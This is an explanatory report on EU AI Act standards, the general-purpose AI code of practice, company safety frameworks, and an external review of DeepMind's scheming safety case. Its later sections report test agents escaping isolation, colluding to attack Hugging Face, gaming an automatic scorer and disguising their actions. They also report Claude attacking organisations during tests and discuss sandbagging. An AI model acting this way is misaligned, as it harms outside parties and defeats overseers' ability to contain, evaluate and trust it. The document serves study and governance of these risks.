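A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. AI used as a safety component in a product covered by these laws is high-risk if the product needs an outside safety check. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which according to National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

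*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, narrows the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI that only improves convenience or performance, unless its failure would endanger somebody. For example, software that schedules a lift to save electricity is excluded unless a fault in it could open the doors between floors.

The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Most of the duties fall on the provider:

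| Article | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life |
| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine them for bias |
| 11 and 12 | Write technical documentation, and make the system log events automatically |
| 13 | Give deployers the information they need to use the system properly |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it |
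| 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| 17 | Run a quality management system |

Article 9 sets out the risk process in this order:

1. Identify and analyse the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks from intended use and from misuse that anyone could reasonably foresee.
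3. Evaluate any further risks that appear in data collected after release.
4. Adopt measures against the risks, in the order that machine builders follow: design changes, then controls, then information and training for deployers.

The provider must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, for each hazard and overall. It must also test the system against measures and thresholds it set beforehand, and consider whether the system could harm children or other vulnerable groups.

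Most of this would be familiar to a maker of machines or medical devices, and the Act uses the engineering definition of risk. But under the Act, harm includes damage to fundamental rights, such as the rights to privacy and equal treatment in the EU's Charter. Most of the uses in Annex III cannot physically injure anyone, but they can damage these rights, for example if software rejects every female applicant.

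### From a request to a presumption

EU product laws have worked this way since 1985. The legislature states essential requirements, and standards bodies write the technical details. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission describes the stages:

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a formal request, after consulting organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups.
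2. Experts in the joint committee JTC 21 write a draft. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers, and CEN and CENELEC report to the Commission every six months.
3. The national standards bodies open the draft to public comment. They normally hold a formal vote on the revised text.
4. The Commission checks the result against the law and its own request. Its checklist covers whether tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices.
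5. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

Citation creates the presumption of conformity only for the legal requirements that the standard covers. A provider that follows EN 18286, for example, is presumed to meet the Act's requirements for quality management, but not those for training data.

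Citation also affects who must assess some products. Suppose a product law lets a toymaker assess its own toy if it follows the toy standards. If the toy contains a high-risk AI safety component, the AI Act allows self-assessment only if the maker has also followed harmonised standards, or specifications written by the Commission, that cover all the Act's technical requirements. EN 18286 does not cover these requirements, so the maker would need an outside body until other standards are ready. The provider of a hiring tool, by contrast, assesses its own tool whether or not standards exist. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor.

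### EN 18286 and the meaning of quality

The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and its overall objective differ from the Act's. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation pursue its own aims for AI responsibly, whereas EN 18286 helps a provider obey the law. In CEN's draft of October 2025, quality means compliance with all the requirements of the Act that apply to providers.

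Article 17 requires a quality management system for every high-risk product a company sells, so the company cannot leave a hiring tool out of scope. The draft standard also has clauses on a strategy for regulatory compliance, suppliers, changes to the AI system, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, as well as a death. A provider that learns its tool has been unlawfully rejecting women may therefore have an incident to report, even though the tool has not broken down.

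One annex to the draft covers consulting the people whose rights a system might affect. Another matches the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse part of its work. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to the European standard from the beginning.

Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 covers a provider's procedures, not whether a hiring tool treats women fairly. The standard that deals most directly with risks to people, prEN 18228, is unfinished.

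### The draft standard on risk management

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May 2026 draft of prEN 18228, uses the engineering definition of risk and counts only harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The broader definition in ISO 31000 would also let a provider count favourable effects, such as faster hiring with a recruitment tool. The draft excludes risks to the organisation itself, such as a fine or lost sales. It counts damage to property or the environment only when that damage can affect people, whereas Guide 51 counts it regardless.

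The process closely resembles ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, from which the committee took some definitions. The draft also shares that standard's main gap, because it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify any acceptable level.

### Ranking job applicants

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. It has learned from employers' past decisions about whom to interview. In a year, employers use it on 10,000 applications, half of them from women. Of these applicants, 500 women and 500 men are well qualified, and 50 of the well-qualified women have a gap in their careers because they were looking after children. The company could work through the draft as follows:

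1. Set the criteria. The company decides how much remaining risk it will accept and collects evidence to support that decision.
2. Describe the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The tool suggests an order in which to read the applications. A busy recruiter may read only those at the top.
3. Trace the path from hazard to harm. The hazard is a model that has learned to mark down career gaps. In the risk scenario, a well-qualified mother applies and gets a low score. The hazardous situation arises when the recruiter stops reading before reaching her name. The harm is that she loses the chance of a job for a reason that mainly affects women.
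4. Estimate the risk. The company runs each application twice, once as written and once with the gap filled in. It finds that 30 of the 50 women would have had an interview without the gap. If one interview in five leads to a job, six of them lose a job.
5. Reduce the risk, starting with the design. The company removes employment dates and retrains the model. The number falls only to 12, because the model can still infer a gap from a person's age and years of experience. A separate program then repeats the test on every new application and alerts the recruiter when the gap changes the result, which rescues eight more. Finally, the company warns employers about the weakness and trains recruiters not to ignore the alerts.
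6. Evaluate what remains. Four women a year still miss an interview because of the gap. The company also has to consider the overall risk, including what the tool does to older or disabled applicants and to everyone's privacy.
7. Monitor the tool in use. If recruiters start to dismiss the alerts, the estimate of four is too low and the company has to revise it.

This work is useful because the company found a form of unintended discrimination and reduced it by 87%, at least in its tests. The second measure works much like a supervision function on a robot.

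### Where no number can be set

To decide whether four is acceptable, the company still has to make a non-technical choice between two correct figures. Four is only 0.04% of the 10,000 applications, but it is 8% of the well-qualified women with a career gap.

A machine builder who accepts one injury in 500 years can point to levels of risk that industry and regulators have long tolerated. No comparable level exists for discrimination. Under EU law, a practice that puts women at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A court decides whether the practice meets this test from the facts of the case, and a woman whom an AI tool unlawfully rejected can sue even if it unlawfully rejected no one else that year.

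American agencies do have a rule of thumb for discrimination, but it would miss the problem here. Under the rule, a selection rate for one group that is below four-fifths of another group's rate suggests discrimination. If the tool rejected all 50 women with career gaps and selected everyone else who was well qualified, 10% of the men and 9% of the women would get interviews. The tool would pass because the ratio of the two rates is 0.9, above the 0.8 threshold.

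The company could compare its tool with human recruiters instead. If recruiters working alone would have turned down ten of the 50 women because of the gap, the company has a good reason to prefer the tool, but this does not make the four remaining rejections lawful.

Rights can also conflict. To find out whether the tool disadvantages disabled applicants, the company may need data about their health. Nobody knows how to weigh a loss of privacy for a thousand people against one fairer decision. The AI Act allows providers to use such sensitive data to detect bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Providers must also restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards.

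The draft of prEN 18228 has an annex on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights, and another on the evidence for such criteria. These annexes may make a provider's reasoning easier to examine, but two careful providers could still accept different levels of risk for the same tool. This could be a problem when the Commission reviews the final standard, because the Commission's checklist discourages wording that leaves room for arbitrary choices.

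### The delay

The Commission issued its first request in May 2023, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* (2025). The Act was still a proposal, so the committee began work on standards for a law whose wording could change. The standards were due by the end of April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a later one in August.

The European Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. It found problems with their structure, scope and amount of technical detail, and with how they fitted together. It replaced the 2023 request with a new one later that year to match the final Act.

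In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC allowed delayed standards to be published without a separate formal vote if they received a favourable vote at the public comment stage. They also assigned small groups of experts to finish the slowest drafts. EN 18286 went out for comment that month but still had a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026. CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. The draft on risk management did not reach the comment stage until May 2026, three years after the first request.

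By then the EU was changing the law's timetable. The European Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on 16 June and the Council approved it on 29 June (European Parliament and Council, 2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. Its stated reasons include the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
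|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | 2 August 2027 | Equivalent rules in machinery law by 2 August 2028 |

The directly applicable part of the Act no longer covers machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation. Until that regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show compliance. For example, the maker of a camera that stops a robot will find the AI rules in the law it already follows for guards and brakes.

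The delay is reasonable for providers, who would otherwise have had to guess what "suitable accuracy" means and perhaps rebuild their systems later. But job applicants must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection, and some will wait longer. If a provider has lawfully sold one copy of a hiring tool before December 2027, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives providers a reason to release early and then avoid improvements. It also matters whether retraining counts as a significant design change, which the Omnibus does not settle.

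### Private committees and public rights

Deciding how a company may justify discriminatory errors is closer to politics than deciding how much force a toy's seam must withstand, which few people would object to leaving to engineers. In July 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission was letting private bodies write such rules without enough openness, and that a few large companies dominated the work. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' employers, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings.

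In its reply, the European Commission argues that the work needs people with technical experience, many of whom work in industry, and that applying its conflict-of-interest rules for official expert groups would exclude companies that provide AI systems. It adds that Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for quality management and risk management, and that the European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness. The EU also funds some of this participation. The funding covers standards work of every kind and averages €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade union confederation.

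The Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. This doesn't settle the complaint about industry, because the Commission holds no official figures and the committee's membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. An "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. A count of members also doesn't show who has time to attend every meeting and draft the text, and the Commission acknowledges that long, costly procedures make it difficult for civil society groups to participate. Publishing the experts' affiliations would let outsiders check both sides' claims.

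CEN and CENELEC answer that anyone can comment on a draft through the national bodies, and that they have done more to inform the public about AI standards than they usually do for other subjects. They point to a dedicated website, an online discussion group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Their rules restrict working documents to participating organisations, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who said what without permission. Such rules can help experts speak freely and compromise, but they also prevent outsiders from finding out which company proposed a clause.

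The other complaint is about access to the finished standards. National standards bodies sell them, and the income helps pay for the bodies' work. Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit founded by the American campaigner Carl Malamud, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toys, and the Commission refused. In a ruling on 5 March 2024, often called the Malamud ruling, the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest required their disclosure.

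The Commission interprets the ruling narrowly. It accepts that it must disclose a standard once it has cited it in the Official Journal, as it now has with EN 18286. It argues that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. On this reading, people can demand a copy of the risk management standard only after the committee has made its choices about rights.

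The European Ombudsman, Anjinho (2026), wrote to the Commission in April to arrange a meeting on whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies. In her decision of 25 November, she found no maladministration, according to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them.

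Even so, the European Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and suggested how. She announced this request on 27 November. Her suggestions are not binding, but prEN 18228 is unfinished, so the Commission still has time to act on them before deciding whether to cite the standard.

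## General-purpose models: the European code of practice and company safety frameworks

A general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can rank job applicants as a specialised hiring tool does, but it can also write software, give medical advice and work as an agent. The AI Act has separate rules for companies that develop such models, with stricter duties for developers of the most capable models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for these models, according to European Parliament Research. It points companies to a voluntary code of practice from 2025 instead. Following the code helps a company show that it obeys the law but, unlike following a harmonised standard, does not create a presumption of conformity.

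### No fixed use and no failure record

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why safety cases from aviation and nuclear power fit general-purpose AI models poorly. Engineers build an aircraft to a specification, but developers train a language model on a simple task, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what it can do. Many of its answers have no settled standard of correctness. A supplier may also change a model without notifying the companies that have built products on it.

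It is therefore hard to state the intended use and foreseeable misuse, which is where the earlier methods start. The SMIRK team could limit their system to country roads in daylight and exclude people lying on the road from its scope. A chatbot accepts any text, and its user may be a student, a nurse or someone who wants to make a weapon.

The worst possible harms also have no failure record. Road deaths are common enough for statisticians to compare driverless cars with human drivers, but nobody has a rate for epidemics started with a chatbot's help. By the formula used earlier for the robot's stop function, a developer would need about 300 years without such a disaster to show, with 95% confidence, that its model causes fewer than one per century, but developers replace their models within months.

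Most developers therefore argue from capability. If a model cannot help a novice make a dangerous virus, the number of novices who ask matters much less. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American model-testing organisation METR, lists twelve developers with published safety policies. The elements it identifies include capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless the developer added safeguards.

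### What the code requires

The code has three chapters. According to the European Commission, the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

In the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), companies commit to managing systemic risks. The AI Act defines these as risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. A company works through four steps:

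1. Identify the risks. The company must always consider four: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of many people or of powerful decision-makers; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It must also look for others, such as risks to infrastructure or privacy, and describe how each could arise.
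2. Analyse them. The company tests the model, studies past incidents, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number or just a word such as "moderate".
3. Decide whether they are acceptable. The company compares the results with risk tiers that it has set in advance, and adds a safety margin.
4. Reduce the risks that are not acceptable, then go back to the first step.

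A company must complete all four steps before it puts a model on the market. During development and after release, it runs lighter tests at set points.

The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. A company therefore has to plan safeguards for the next tier before it builds a model that needs them, and estimate when it will build one.

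The safety margin is necessary because tests are imprecise. Suppose a company places a model in a higher cyberattack tier if it can complete 40% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, and its model completes 12 of 40, or 30%. The upper 95% confidence bound on the true success rate is about 43%, so the model may already belong in the higher tier. Outsiders may also get better results by giving the model tools the testers lacked. A cautious company would therefore act at about 20%.

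A company may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess it again. But the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, as under ISO/IEC 42001, and the code sets no maximum probability for any of the four risks. Companies must send their complete criteria to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The office can therefore compare different companies' limits.

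### Safeguards, evidence and reports

Safeguards can include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse some requests, monitoring what people ask it, and giving access only to vetted users. These safeguards must withstand attempts to get round them. Companies must also protect the model's weights from theft. They should prepare for attacks by a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million, and by insiders, which the code says can include AI models.

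Before release, the company writes a model report, which has much the same content as a safety case, though the code does not call it one. The company explains why the risks are acceptable, which foreseeable conditions would overturn that conclusion, and how it decided to proceed. The report includes the test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office does not see only favorable ones. For its most capable models, the company generally has to update the report at least every six months.

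The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on sale, but does not have to approve it first. The UN regulation on driverless cars is stricter, because an authority checks the safety case before sale.

The code is stricter about how companies run their tests. Evaluators must try to bring out everything the model can do, using at least the methods a relevant attacker could use. They must also reduce the chance of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

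Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is reasonable while there are few qualified evaluators, but a company in a hurry has little reason to search hard.

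If a model contributes to a serious incident, the company has to report it within a fixed time of learning that the model was involved:

| Incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

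The first report covers what happened and whom it harmed. The company can leave its root cause analysis for the final report, which is due within 60 days of the incident being resolved.

Commitment 8 divides responsibility for these risks inside the company. It describes one arrangement that a company can adopt to meet the requirement:

| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight of how the company manages risk | A committee of the board |
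| Ownership of the risks and the response to incidents | Executives such as the head of research or product |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | An executive who does not also run research or products |
| Assurance to the board that the process is adequate | The head of internal audit, with outside help as appropriate |

Under this arrangement, someone besides the executive who wants to launch a model also judges whether it is safe. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the commitment and gives companies a checklist for it.

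### Google DeepMind's framework

Several companies had their own frameworks before the code existed and have since adapted them. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company's practices align with the code and with Californian law. The framework has tiers for the same four risks that the code specifies.

Google DeepMind published the current version of its framework, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), in April. It defines critical capability levels, each the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. These levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and AI research that a model speeds up or carries out itself. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below them so that a model does not cross a critical level unnoticed between assessments. Version 3.1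 also adds tracked capability levels for significant but less severe risks.

Google DeepMind regards a model's risk as acceptable if the model reaches none of these critical levels. If it reaches one, the company uses a safety case to help assess the risk that remains after its safeguards.

The code requires the risks to be acceptable before a company continues to develop a model or use it internally. Google DeepMind protects the weights of models that reach a critical level, but it requires its other safeguards against misuse only for release outside the company. It requires safeguards against risks from AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend) for both external release and high-risk internal use, but not for further development.

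The framework also lets Google DeepMind consider other companies' models when judging the risk of a release. If a similarly capable model is already public and has few safeguards, releasing another one probably adds little risk. This is often true of a single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the tracked levels but criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

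These levels can affect company decisions. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI did not wait for proof that Astra was dangerous, which is the right way to use a threshold when the tests are uncertain.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

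In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy matched capability levels with the safeguards they required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February, dropping the unilateral commitment to pause. This version separates what Anthropic commits to doing on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a Russian summary of the announcement, gives three reasons for the changes: capability thresholds had proved less clear than Anthropic expected, regulation was moving slowly, and one company could hardly meet the highest safeguard requirements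 by itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has sections on a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review.

Anthropic makes a serious argument that a pause by one careful company could leave the lead to less careful ones. However, a commitment to pause is useful only if it still holds when pausing hurts the company. If the safeguards are nearly impossible for one company to achieve, Anthropic is in the situation in which it had promised to stop.

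### The claim that Gemini could not scheme

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that it could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that conflict with its developers' intentions. They did not try to prove that the model had good aims, which nobody knows how to do, but that it lacked the abilities it would need. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe the argument as follows:

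- Claim: Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm through scheming when people use it inside the company.
  - Claim: to cause such harm, a model would need both situational awareness, meaning knowledge of itself and its surroundings, and the ability to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans. Evidence: published research and Google DeepMind's own analysis of threats.
  - Claim: the model lacks at least one of these abilities. Evidence: its poor results on tests designed to measure them.

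If a burglar needs both a key and the alarm code, showing that he lacks one of them is enough to show that he can't get in. A critic therefore has to show either that harm is possible without the ability said to be missing, or that the tests do not establish that it is missing.

### Why safety cases can mislead their authors

In 2006 a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led an independent review of the accident, reported in 2009 that the people responsible for the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. They treated the work as a paper exercise and missed the danger that caused the fire.

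Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and give too little weight to evidence that it isn't. She recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe instead.

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, keeps the safety case but has authors and reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could fail. They must either answer each defeater or state the doubt that remains, assess its risk and explain why it is acceptable. They can also write a counter-case, a structured argument that the system is not safe enough.

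The method also requires them to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that a model lacks some dangerous ability. A model without the ability fails the tests 95% of the time, while a model that has it and tries its best fails 5% of the time. If the model fails, the reviewer can be almost 99% confident that it lacks the ability. But if half of all capable models would fail on purpose, the reviewer can be only 88% confident. Deliberate failure is a particular problem when testing for stealth, because a model that is good at stealth might be able to hide it during the test.

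Assurance 2.0 cannot ensure that an author searches hard for defeaters, which is a reason to have outsiders review the case as well.

### What the reviewers found

Six reviewers applied the method to the Gemini case, each working about one day a week for three months. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved. Bloomfield was one of the reviewers, so this was not an independent test of his method.

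Barrett and colleagues praised Google DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument but found problems with its scope. The safety case does not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose a definition, which included more than $1 billion in losses or at least 100 deaths from a single incident. It also does not specify whether the claim covers the model alone or the model with tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" means use by a research team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

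They then looked for cases of serious harm without exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Ordinary checks failed to stop the change in both cases, even though nobody was hiding anything.

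Of the two incidents, only the CrowdStrike failure meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, and both were accidents. A scheming model would still have to get a harmful change past its overseers, but if they can miss one that nobody is trying to hide, the model may need much less stealth than the most skilled humans have. The reviewers also found little support for Google DeepMind's claim that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. The claim rested on a short comparison with how companies supervise employees, although AI can work faster than people can check its work.

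On the second branch of the argument, Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked the abilities on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in real use. Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. The argument also depends on the model lacking certain abilities. Some of these make a model more useful, and developers are working to improve them, so the argument could quickly become outdated.

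The reviewers judged the document by the standards for a deployment decision, but it may have been only a research exercise. Some of what they found missing, such as a full hazard analysis, may exist but be unpublished. They still had good reason to conclude that nobody should approve a deployment on the published argument alone.

They recommend that developers state which decision a safety case supports, define the harm and the system the case covers, describe how people will use and oversee the system, and say how long the argument remains valid. Reviewers should analyse the risks themselves before reading the developer's analysis, so that it does not limit what they look for. Developers should publish as much as they can and give trusted reviewers controlled access to the rest. The reviewers also want evidence about how the company works, since testing the product is not enough for a high-risk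 decision.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework now includes a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. The framework requires an assessment of the remaining risk when a model reaches this level, but it requires a safety case only at the critical levels.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran the agents in environments meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

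Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. These agents looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers, and they joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

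This fits a more general finding by METR (2026), which had reported in June that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the task or appear to have done so. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. That is somewhat reassuring about the agents' motives, but their motives made little difference to how Hugging Face was affected.

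The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They did not examine earlier incidents during training or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

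They found that the agents together achieved things that none could have achieved alone, so a safety case based on tests of one agent may underestimate what a large group can do. They also found that agents disguised some of their actions, on a small scale, in about 7% of the evaluated records. A developer that uses such records as evidence therefore needs another way to check them.

### Which duties applied before release

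All of this happened during testing, before any sale to a customer. The code has several duties that apply at this stage:

- The company must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout development.
- It may continue development or use only if it judges the risks acceptable.
- It must protect itself against models acting as insiders, for example by isolating them so that they cannot copy themselves out.
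- It must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved.

But the full assessment, the outside evaluation and the model report are due only before a model goes on the market. A company may therefore run its most dangerous tests before anyone outside has examined the model or its containment. Testing a model's offensive skills is itself hazardous, and the operator of a chemical plant would not wait until the product was ready to sell before analyzing the hazards of making it.

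The code also requires tiers to be based on capability, but including a model's tendencies is optional. OpenAI was running the test because it already expected the models to have some hacking ability. A tier based only on capability would not measure the agents' willingness to use that ability on an outside company, which was at least as important.

The code leaves it to the company to analyse the root cause of an incident. METR has called for independent investigators to do this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Aviation accident investigators have comparable access, and the brief study at OpenAI shows that a company can grant some of it voluntarily.

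### Enforcement in the EU

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack. Anthropic disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which Claude reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but that the office had judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. By late November the Commission had asked for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

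Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales.

The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers argue that this means the Commission has no authority over tests before release, while people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk. The code's duties during development may not settle the question, because companies follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, and it cannot extend the Act to exempt work.

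In an open letter, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, from evaluating models to removing them from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including how much computing power a company has used and what its tests found.

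## Using the methods on products that contain no AI

Most of the methods in these cases are older than machine learning. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988, and makers of machines and medical devices already followed a risk process similar to the one in the AI Act. An engineer who applies such a method to a pump or a bridge is therefore often using something that came from conventional engineering in the first place. But some methods changed when they were adapted for AI, and a few of the newer forms are useful for products without AI.

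### Four strategies for safety

In *Principles of engineering safety* (2008), Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson reviewed 24 principles that safety engineers use and grouped them into four strategies. Kush Varshney of IBM looked for a counterpart to each strategy in machine learning in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016).

| Strategy | Conventional example | Varshney's counterpart |
|---|---|---|
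| Inherently safe design | Keeping less of a toxic chemical on site | Models that people can interpret, without inputs that have no causal link to the outcome |
| Safety reserves | A beam that can carry more than its expected load | Training a model to perform acceptably even if real data differ from the training data |
| Safe failure | Train brakes that close when they lose air pressure | A model that declines to answer when it is unsure and passes the case to a person |
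| Procedural safeguards | Inspections and staff training | Audits, published data and interfaces that help users avoid mistakes |

Möller and Hansson stress the difference between risk, where engineers know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they do not. Spare strength in a beam gives some protection even against loads that nobody thought of, which a calculation of probability would leave out. Varshney adopts this distinction and defines safety as reducing both the risk of harm and the uncertainty about it.

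A bridge designer has little reason to borrow Varshney's versions of these methods, because the conventional versions are often stronger. Engineers can state a beam's reserve in kilonewtons, but there is no agreed unit for how far a factory may differ from a model's training images. A train brake closes because of how it is built, whereas a model has to detect that a case is difficult before it can pass it on.

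### Two ways to look for hazards

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) dates from a US military procedure of 1949. Engineers list the ways each part of a product could fail and work out the effects. In a common version, they score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first.

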